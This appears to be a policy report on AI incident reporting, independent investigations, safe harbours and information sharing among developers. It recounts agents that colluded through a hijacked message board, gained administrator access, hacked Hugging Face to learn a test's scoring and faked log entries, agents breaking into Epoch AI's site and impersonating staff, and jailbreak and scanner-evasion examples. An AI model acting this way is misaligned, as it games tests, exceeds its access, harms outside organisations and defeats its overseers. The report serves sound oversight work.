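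Shorter reports would help. If officials could sort a standard form in five minutes, ten or eleven of them could handle the 65,000 reports, though they would need colleagues to follow up the serious ones. Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*, reports that CISA's recent changes to its form cut duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to read first. Spotting links between incidents matters for AI because one model may serve thousands of deployers. Fifty hospitals might each report a single misplaced booking, and only an office that knew they all used the same model would suspect a faulty update.

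A sensible arrangement would give developers a short deadline for reporting control incidents and let them send near misses in monthly batches. Deployers would report serious harm promptly and could use a short form for everything else. This would require an agreed severity scale, and Matias and Zhang observe that no standards for AI incident reports yet exist. It would also require candour from companies. Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they want to make reporting cheaper. Lower costs will not remove the fear of lawsuits. Proposals such as safe harbours address that fear by protecting companies that report promptly and candidly from some penalties.

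### Outsiders affected by an incident

Most of these rules cover reporting to governments, and victims may not be told. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Its practices include coordinating with affected parties and giving outsiders a channel to report problems. But victims cannot enforce either practice, and the channel helps only those who already suspect that an AI agent was responsible. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no obvious way to tell that their tip came from a model.

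The binding rules offer victims little more. A California report about the Medicare breach would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services, and an EU report to Brussels, but neither rule would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. State breach laws protect people whose personal information leaks, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal information. Victims would also find it hard to use the main US hacking law, which requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, because it is unclear who that person would be when an agent acts by itself.

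Legislators could add a duty to notify the affected organisation directly, with its own deadline. The first message could be short, saying which system the agent entered, when, and whom to call. The organisation could then check its records and close the security gap while the developer was still investigating. It might also find damage that the developer cannot see, since the developer has the agent's logs but not the organisation's. Developers would have to find the right contact, which takes effort when an agent has accessed hundreds of websites. For a government health portal, a phone call to the agency that runs it would have been enough.

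## Investigating incidents and returning the lessons

A brief incident report cannot prevent a repeat until someone finds out why the incident happened and passes the answer to everyone who runs the same risk. Suppose the hospital's agent gives a caller with stroke symptoms an appointment for the following week. Prevention then takes six steps:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** The hospital and the developer save the recording, the agent's logs and the exact versions of the model and its instructions before an update replaces them.
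2. **Reconstruct events.** Investigators work out what the caller said, what the agent did and who could have stepped in.
3. **Find the causes.** The model may have misunderstood the caller, or the hospital's list of urgent symptoms may have been too short.
4. **Recommend changes.** These may fall to the hospital, the developer or both.
5. **Check the changes.** Someone replays this call and others like it to see whether the agent now gets them right.
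6. **Tell others.** Every hospital that uses the same model or a similar list hears about the fault.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. A cause can lie in the system itself (for example, its training data), in its surroundings (such as hostile instructions in an email) or in the agent's reasoning, as when it misunderstands a request. The paper also lists the records that would help investigators tell these causes apart: activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the agent's tools.

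Even with good logs, it can be hard to tell why a model did something. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a model may take a harmful action for benign reasons, and that researchers who investigated alarming behaviour have mostly found such explanations. The reason determines the remedy. Clearer permissions will help if an agent misread them, but not if it understood them and went ahead anyway.

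### How OpenAI's agents came to breach Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how these steps can go wrong. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and use one particular flaw, but for an estimated 30–40% of the tasks this was impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents with impossible tasks then looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in an internal software store and used it as a message board. Over five days, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scoring worked. Their reasoning shows they knew the attack was out of bounds.

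OpenAI had tried to fix part of the problem a few days earlier. In late June, agents had gained administrator access to the software store and were already using it to communicate. Their traffic caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, dealt with the weakness behind the administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the store. It let the experiments restart on 7 July.

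By the next day, agents were exchanging messages through the new copy, and by 13 July they had administrator access again. The repair dealt with one weakness, but agents with impossible tasks still had a reason to cheat and a shared place to write. The switch also wiped the old board's messages, which could have shown investigators how the agents' cooperation developed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several other signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

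On 16 July, Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack on its systems without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, which gave people at risk a useful warning before anyone had established the cause.

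### What the outside investigators could see

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the breach. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis the same day. They had spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models to analyse the material.

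The choice of transcripts affected what the investigators could learn. For their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. They could learn from these what intruders did, but not how many agents used the board without joining the attack. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a search for any agent that had used the main board. The investigators greatly expanded and revised their report as the evidence improved.

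At least 7% of the transcripts used as evidence contained entries that agents had faked. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler fakes. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. The investigators did not catch them lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

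OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out message boards that agents had used during training since May, and an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. METR published a guide to such investigations on 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI. Three of the guide's questions were out of scope: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the analysis, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained.

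The outsiders therefore reconstructed events and explained much of the agents' reasoning, while OpenAI decided what to change. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI promises tighter security for research systems, monitoring of models' reasoning, changes to training and a central process for responding to incidents. Wijk and colleagues did not see this report before publication, and their job did not include assessing the plan.

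Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in the same way. Fortune (2026) uses the comparison to argue for a regulator that can compel AI companies to hand over evidence. The criticism of the scope is fair, but OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way. The outsiders published within seven weeks of the attack, whereas crash investigators often need a year or more.

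### California, Brussels and the Senate

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) notes. It also sent the European Commission a report on an incident in May in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

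The EU's AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their summer breaches. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January.

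The legal basis is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' breaches happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission loses this argument, it will have little power over testing, where agents caused the summer's most serious incidents.

A formal investigation could obtain evidence that OpenAI withheld from METR and Redwood. But it would aim to decide whether a company broke the law, and a company facing a large fine will have lawyers check every answer. GovAI notes that EU rules do not require independent investigations of incidents, or require developers to routinely share the lessons across the industry. The Commission could therefore fine OpenAI without any other developer learning how to avoid the same breach.

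The US Senate has had less success. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, IAPP (2026) reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then declined to appear at a hearing on 30 September, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

### How aviation separates learning from punishment

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

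The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by setting up a reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began receiving the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use this Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes phone the person who sent it for details, and remove anything that would identify that person.

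The FAA also cannot use people's reports to punish them. It waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

NASA has received more than two million reports, with roughly 100,000 a year arriving in recent years. When its analysts spot a hazard, they alert those who can remove it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer, but NASA cannot order them to act. The analysts also publish lessons in a monthly newsletter.

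The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It can also compel people to give evidence. Airlines and manufacturers supply specialists, but the board decides what caused the accident. US law keeps the board's report out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can hear the underlying facts. The board can only recommend changes, but the Department of Transportation must answer recommendations addressed to it within 90 days, and the board tracks what happens next.

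Several of these features would suit AI. Developers might be more candid with a body that cannot punish them, and an investigator with legal powers could set its own dates and questions. A deadline for answering recommendations would be easy to copy. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and treats who receives reports, whether reporters are anonymous and how reports are followed up as separate design choices, so a government could adopt some of these features without the others.

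Anonymity would be harder to copy. NASA can hide one airline crew among thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their rivals could probably guess which one had written a report. Anonymity would work better for hospitals and other deployers. Developers also have less incentive to report than pilots do, because explaining how their safeguards failed may help a competitor. A pilot who reports a confusing chart may have to fly the same approach again, and loses little by helping other airlines' crews.

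Speed is another difficulty. Aircraft stay in service for decades, so a lesson is still useful after a two-year investigation, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. AI investigators would need to send out preliminary warnings, as Hugging Face did, and correct them later.

### Why reports can rise while incidents fall

Doctors in many countries can report suspected side effects of drugs to a regulator, but most side effects go unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 that compared reports with better estimates of the true number. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

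Suppose a drug harms 1,000 patients in a year and doctors report 6% of the cases, so the regulator receives 60 reports. The next year, safer prescribing cuts the number of harmed patients to 500, while a publicity campraign raises the reporting rate to 18%, so the regulator receives 90 reports. Anyone who judged the drug by the number of reports would conclude that it had become 50% more dangerous, even though it harmed half as many patients.

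Multiplying the number of reports by a standard factor does not correct for underreporting. Sixty reports would mean about 330 harmed patients if 82% of cases go unreported, and 3,000 if 98% do. The number of AI incident reports also depends on how good each developer's monitor is.

Reports can show that a kind of failure exists and how it happens, but measuring how often it happens requires searching a known number of cases. Anthropic did this for its own hacking tests, checking 141,006 runs and finding six in which its models had reached the live systems of three outside organisations, according to the news site TechFeed. That is about 4 in every 100,000 runs.

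This figure is much more useful than "three incidents", but it applies only to those tests. According to their instructions, there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. The figure does not measure how often a model would break out of a properly closed environment.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 Zaheed Kara of GovAI, a research organisation, proposed seven changes to the reporting rules in US states and the EU. The table pairs each change with the relevant part of the Hugging Face case.

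| Recommendation | Relevance to the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Agents had broken OpenAI's limits before they attacked Hugging Face |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The agents were taking a test inside the company |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI invited outsiders voluntarily and set their scope |
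| Make it easier to trace agents to their source | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | OpenAI wiped the earlier message board |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI faces a lawsuit and possible fines |
| Require plans to fix failures, follow-up checks and shared lessons | OpenAI restarted its tests after an inadequate repair |

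The last recommendation might have done the most to prevent the attack. Between 4 and 7 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over an internal system. If an outsider had needed to approve the repair, they could have asked whether agents could still communicate with one another. Such a check would also have delayed OpenAI's tests, and companies would resist having one after every minor fault. It makes sense to require a check only when an agent has gained access nobody meant it to have.

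The usefulness of independent investigations depends on who decides which incidents are serious enough to investigate, who pays the investigators, and whether there are people to do the work who understand frontier models but do not depend on the companies for employment. METR and Redwood needed access to OpenAI's staff and computing power, and they still had to trust OpenAI's models to read most of the evidence. A public investigator would need its own tools for reading evidence, preferably built on a model from a developer other than the one under investigation.

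Tracing agents is probably the most technically difficult of the seven. Developers could attach an identifier to their agents' traffic, but an agent that breaks out of a test may not carry it, and anyone running an open model could remove it. Even partial coverage would help victims, who could at least contact the large developers with specific information.

### What a safe harbour would buy

Whether a safe harbour's protection from penalties leads to more reports depends on how likely concealed incidents are to be discovered. Suppose a developer expects a $1 million fine whether it reports an incident or is caught concealing it, and sees a 10% chance of being caught. Concealment then costs $100,000 on average, so the safe harbour would have to cut the fine for reporting by more than 90% to make reporting cheaper.

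If concealment carried a further $3 million fine, silence would cost the developer $400,000 on average (10% of $4 million), so a discount of just over 60% would be enough to make reporting cheaper. If better tracing of agents also raised the chance of discovery to 50%, silence would cost $2 million on average, and the developer would report without any discount. Governments can therefore encourage reporting through leniency, heavier fines for concealment, and better detection. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, recommends a similar combination of liability protection, penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors.

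By the same reasoning, a safe harbour is most useful for near misses inside a company, which outsiders would otherwise rarely discover. It would have helped little in the Hugging Face case, because the victim had already gone public.

The drawback is that someone who deserves a remedy may lose it. Hawley argued at the Senate hearing that AI developers should follow an ordinary principle of American law: "if you break it, you pay for it." The day before, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI over the breach under California's computer-access law, seeking a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If reporting an incident promptly blocked lawsuits like this one, a developer could escape responsibility for damage to others and would have less reason to spend money on containment.

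Aviation offers a better bargain. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional mistake, but crash victims can still sue the airline. A safe harbour for AI could waive or reduce a regulator's fines, preserve victims' right to sue, and exclude companies that conceal evidence or repeat a failure they knew about. Officials would sometimes struggle to apply the last exclusion. OpenAI, for example, repaired its software store before restarting, so officials would have to decide whether the company should have realised that the repair was inadequate.

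But a waiver of fines may not be enough to persuade companies to report. California's maximum fine is small for a large developer, which probably worries more about lawsuits and lost customers. Legislators could keep the report out of court while leaving the logs and other facts available, much as they have done for the safety board's reports. GovAI sensibly suggests a pilot, because nobody yet knows how much protection developers would need. The pilot should cover near misses first, because no victim would lose a claim.

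### Voluntary reports and public databases

Some organisations publish incidents without any safe harbour. In October 2026 the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI, tried to break into it and impersonated its staff. Trajectory twice redirected them to a copy of the site, but both times they recognised it as a copy and went back to the real one.

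Neely (2026) recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory and Epoch published their own accounts on the same day. Trajectory admitted that its oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that firms running such tests get informed consent beforehand, monitor the agents throughout and report fully afterwards.

Neely argues that each organisation was open because it knew the other would publish, and that voluntary reports like these will shape later regulation. That pressure probably helped here, but it requires a victim who notices the intrusion and can find out who caused it. The Philadelphia police, for instance, could put no such pressure on Anthropic over the false tip. The Trajectory case also shows how slowly organisations learn from each other's incidents. OpenAI's breach had already shown in July what agents given impossible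 tasks may do, yet three months later Trajectory's agents could still reach someone else's website.

Public databases could help spread lessons more widely. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers maintain, held more than 2,000 reports of harm from AI by 2024. It and similar collections do not depend on companies disclosing their own failures, and they include small deployers and everyday harms that frontier AI laws do not cover. Before buying a booking agent, a hospital could search them for failures of similar systems.

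The contents of AI incident databases depend on what journalists and members of the public happen to notice. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the databases relied mainly on reports from citizens, data entry by volunteers and irregular donations. They also contain few near misses, which seldom make the news.

Automation makes a database cheaper to run but does not improve its evidence. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents. Its entry on the summer's breaches, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), carries an AI-generated summary of press coverage. Readers of the summary learn that agents escaped from tests and hacked other companies, but not that OpenAI had repaired the wrong fault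 a few days earlier.

CSET recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. A shared case number would make these reports more useful by letting researchers connect a newspaper story with the developer's report and the investigators' findings. Without a hospital report, the misplaced stroke appointment would enter a public database only if the patient's family or a nurse spoke out, and the entry would probably not name the model.

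## Information sharing between AI developers

A warning from a rival can alert a developer to a danger before it causes a public incident. Suppose a company finds that its model will explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen when the question is disguised as a page from a laboratory diary. Other companies' models may have the same weakness. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues designed strings of text to get past the safeguards of small open models and found that many also worked on chatbots from OpenAI and Google. A rival that hears about the diary trick could block it before anyone tries it on the rival's own model.

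### What rivals could tell each other, and what it would cost them

| Information | Example | How a rival could use it | What the sender risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The diary trick | Block it in its own model | A leak that shows attackers how to use it |
| Misuse pattern | Criminals who split a hacking job across many accounts | Look for the same pattern | Revealing customer data and monitoring methods |
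| Dangerous capability | A test in which a model helped novices with a harmful task | Run the same test sooner | Revealing what an unreleased model can do |
| Failed safeguard | An agent that disguised a password to get past a scanner | Test its own scanner | Giving regulators or plaintiffs an admission |

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each company that receives a working jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) has a 1% chance of leaking it, the overall chance is about 4% with four recipients and 63% with a hundred. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the most dangerous details within a small group.

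The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by large AI developers, warns in its May 2026 issue brief that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Its director, Chris Meserole, also raises export controls as a concern. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) asked Congress for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under export-control and antitrust law.

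### A group of five

Even a company with no legal worries may prefer not to share its findings. Suppose each of five developers loses 3 units by sharing, while each of the other four gains 2. If all five share, each gains 8 and loses 3, for a net gain of 5. A developer that withholds its findings while the others share gains the full 8.

| Number of other developers that share | Net gain from sharing | Net gain from withholding |
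|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 |

Withholding is better by 3 in every row. If all five developers follow this reasoning, nobody shares and everyone gets 0.

Economists found the same problem in cybersecurity. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) showed that sharing lets companies reach a given level of security for less money, but that unless they have further incentives, each will try to use the others' information without sharing its own. Gal-Or and Ghose were more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, sharing information leads companies to spend more on security, and vice versa, and the benefits are larger when companies sell similar products. Frontier developers sell similar products, but a report of a dangerous capability may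 help a rival build a better model, which is less of a concern when banks exchange the addresses of malicious websites.

A group can change the incentives by giving information only to members that contribute. A developer that withholds then gets 0 instead of 8, so it does better to share and get 5. This requires the group to detect withholding. If the group catches a withholder with probability p before giving it any information, the withholder gets 8(1 − p) on average. Sharing is better only if p is above 3/8.

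Smaller groups need better detection because their members lose less if they are caught withholding. With three developers, the group must catch more than 75% of withholders. With two, the burden of sharing outweighs the benefit, even if both share. Legal protection would help groups of any size. If it reduced the burden of sharing from 3 to 1, a group of five would need to catch only 12.5% of withholders.

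Permanent expulsion deters withholding even when detection is much weaker. Suppose the five developers exchange findings every quarter and value each quarter's benefits at 90% of the previous quarter's. A developer that always shares gets 5 a quarter, for a total value of 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50. One that withholds gets 8 a quarter until the group catches and expels it, which happens with probability p each quarter. Even if it keeps what it has already received, its expected total is 8/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)), which is less than 50 once p exceeds about 7%.

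But members might hesitate to expel a leading developer, since its customers would then be exposed to flaws that the other members knew about. Withholding is also hard to prove, because a member that reports nothing may have found nothing. A group could require a minimum number of contributions, but members could meet the quota with trivial ones. An outside researcher might provide better evidence by discovering that a member fixed a serious flaw months earlier without telling the group.

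### Competition law

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Warning a competitor about a jailbreak does not restrain trade, and the two federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust concerns. An agreement to delay new models carries far more antitrust risk. Some conversations fall in between. For example, a developer might tell a rival that its next model can help novices make a pathogen and that the release is planned for March. The release date is commercial information that the rival does not need.

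These distinctions became more important in September 2026. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. Anyone trying to prove such an agreement would want records of meetings where rivals discussed dangerous capabilities, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to skip those meetings.

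AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption for joint slowdowns, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

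Guidance seems the better remedy for ordinary warnings too, but it has to arrive in time. Just Security notes that companies often wait months for the agencies' opinion on a proposed collaboration, which is too long when a jailbreak is already spreading. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) explains that the agencies are now updating their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. The new guidelines could include worked examples of permitted AI warnings, so that developers would not have to ask each time.

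On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks announced a bill with a narrower exemption, which would protect companies that share information about defined national security risks (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). According to PolicyRisk, the protection would be an affirmative defence, so a company could still be sued and would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security. Companies would therefore be less likely to lose a case, but would still have to pay to defend it.

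The bill would also let companies coordinate defensive measures, according to Capitol Releases. These can be hard to distinguish from boycotts. If five developers all cut off a customer that one of them suspects of copying its model, they might call it a joint defence, while the customer might call it a boycott. A similar amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June explicitly excluded boycotts from protection.

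### The channels that exist

| Channel | Members | Scope | Legal protection | Known output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities of frontier AI | Private agreement, with antitrust safeguards | Jailbreak collections, safety protocols, evaluation datasets | Running since March 2025 |
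| Cybersecurity sharing centres (ISACs) | Organisations in one industry, such as health care or banking | Cyber threats and defences | A 2015 federal law, due to expire on 11 December 2026 | Alerts and threat data | Running |
| Proposed AI sharing centre (AI-ISAC) | Undecided | Threats to AI security | Undecided | None known | Under discussion in February 2026, with no launch date |

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a deliberately narrow arrangement, aimed at major risks such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Recipients can use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or safeguards. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged jailbreak collections and other material, and that this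 had supported efforts to make their models safer.

That is encouraging, but the Forum has not said how many warnings there were or how many fixes followed. A commenter notes in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the full agreement is not public either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a member that withholds information loses access to everyone else's, the condition that made sharing worthwhile in the five-developer example.

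The summer's breakouts would have been a good test of the agreement, because agents from four of the six members escaped from test environments and the agreement covers dangerous capabilities related to model autonomy. But the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists no updates after May. It is unclear whether the first company to notice a breakout warned the others.

The Forum's limited membership is another weakness. Just Security points out that neither SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, nor any start-up belongs to it. An attacker whose jailbreak stops working on members' models can try it on non-members' models. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with other frontier developers, which would help, though each new recipient is another possible source of leaks.

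A presidential directive in 1998 encouraged American industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, or ISACs. Hospitals can join one for health care, and technology companies have their own. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share cyber threat information without antitrust liability, according to ArcaMax. The Act would probably cover a warning about hidden instructions that make AI agents leak patients' records. A finding that a model can help novices make a pathogen fits the Act much less easily, because the threat is not to a computer system.

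Congress has repeatedly extended the law for short periods, and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). If the law lapsed, lawyers would have to reconsider arrangements that relied on it, though sharing would not automatically become illegal.

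The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned the job jointly to the White House's cyber director, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the Department of Homeland Security. Seven months later, an official at the cybersecurity agency CISA said the centre was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

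IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing centres instead. Meserole likewise told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. This makes sense for attacks on software, which the centres already understand. But the centres would need new expertise to judge whether a biological test result is alarming, which the Forum's members are better placed to do.

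Meanwhile, in July 2026, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse where AI developers and operators of essential services share software flaws that AI has found. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that one aim is to avoid duplicated work. Gold Eagle has begun to collect and rank flaws, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. It could take over part of the AI-ISAC's job, but flaws in software, such as a hospital's, differ from flaws in a model's safeguards.

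### Whether cybersecurity sharing works

There is little direct evidence that sharing centres prevent attacks. Comparing members with non-members would be misleading, because companies that join probably already take security more seriously. Researchers have learned more by examining what participants share.

*Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) studied a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members that formed to fight online crime during the COVID-19 pandemic. The group mostly collected information that the security industry already had. Its blocklist drifted towards ordinary scams, and only a few per cent of the web addresses on it related to COVID-19. But the group was most useful when it kept to the subject it had formed to cover, since existing systems already knew of only about a quarter of the COVID-19 addresses when the group listed them, compared with 58% for the whole list.

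Participation can also collapse. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the volume of threat data shared through CISA's automated exchange had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a federal agency had stopped contributing. A system that depends on a few large contributors can lose most of its value when one leaves, and the Forum has only six members.

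These findings support the Forum's choice of a narrow scope. They also suggest that it should publish how many of its warnings were new to the recipients, since everybody may already have known most of the jailbreaks in a large collection.

### More flaws than fixes

A warning is only useful if the recipient acts on it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws, so that they can secure their systems before attackers gain similar tools. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports a count by the security firm VulnCheck of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% of the reported flaws were marked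 as fixed.

The true share may be higher, because maintainers can repair a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. Some reports are also recent, and some flaws may be too minor to fix. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them.

Suppose a small team of maintainers can fix ten flaws a week and used to receive eight reports a week. AI tools raise that number to 50. The backlog grows by 40 a week and passes 1,000 in six months. Faster sharing would only lengthen the queue. But if 5% of the reports are critical, the team could promptly fix the two or three critical flaws reported each week if it knew which ones they were. Whoever sends the reports can help by ranking them, checking that each flaw is real and proposing a repair.

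Developers that exchange warnings about AI models could receive more warnings than they can act on. Blocking one phrase may take an hour, but correcting the underlying weakness may require more training and a new round of tests. If a developer receives 200 jailbreaks from its rivals and has staff to deal with 20, it needs to know which ones give access to the most dangerous information. The sender usually knows what a jailbreak gives access to, and could say so in the first line of the warning.

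## Information passed between developers and deployers

A developer may learn of a flaw in its model only if an organisation that runs the model complains, and after correcting the flaw it still has to reach the organisations that run the model. Suppose the hospital bought its booking agent from a software vendor, which built it on the developer's model. The developer should give the vendor information on the model's capabilities, known limits and test results, along with instructions for use and notices of new versions, and the vendor should pass these on to the hospital. The hospital should send logs and reports of failures, complaints and unexpected uses to the vendor, which should pass them on to the developer. EU law calls both companies providers, because the developer provides a model and the vendor provides an AI system.

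### What the AI Act asks of each party

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to give vendors documentation that lets them understand what the model can and cannot do. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into and the developer's rules on acceptable use. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces the more precise duties of developers that signed the code of practice. These developers must update the documentation for new versions of a model, keep earlier editions for ten years after the model's release, and normally answer a vendor's request for further information within 14 days.

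None of this goes to the hospital, which depends on the vendor's instructions for use.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote parts of Article 25, which divides responsibility along the supply chain. The vendor of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the vendor will get. The new text includes AI models among the things supplied, and companies that break these rules can now be fined.

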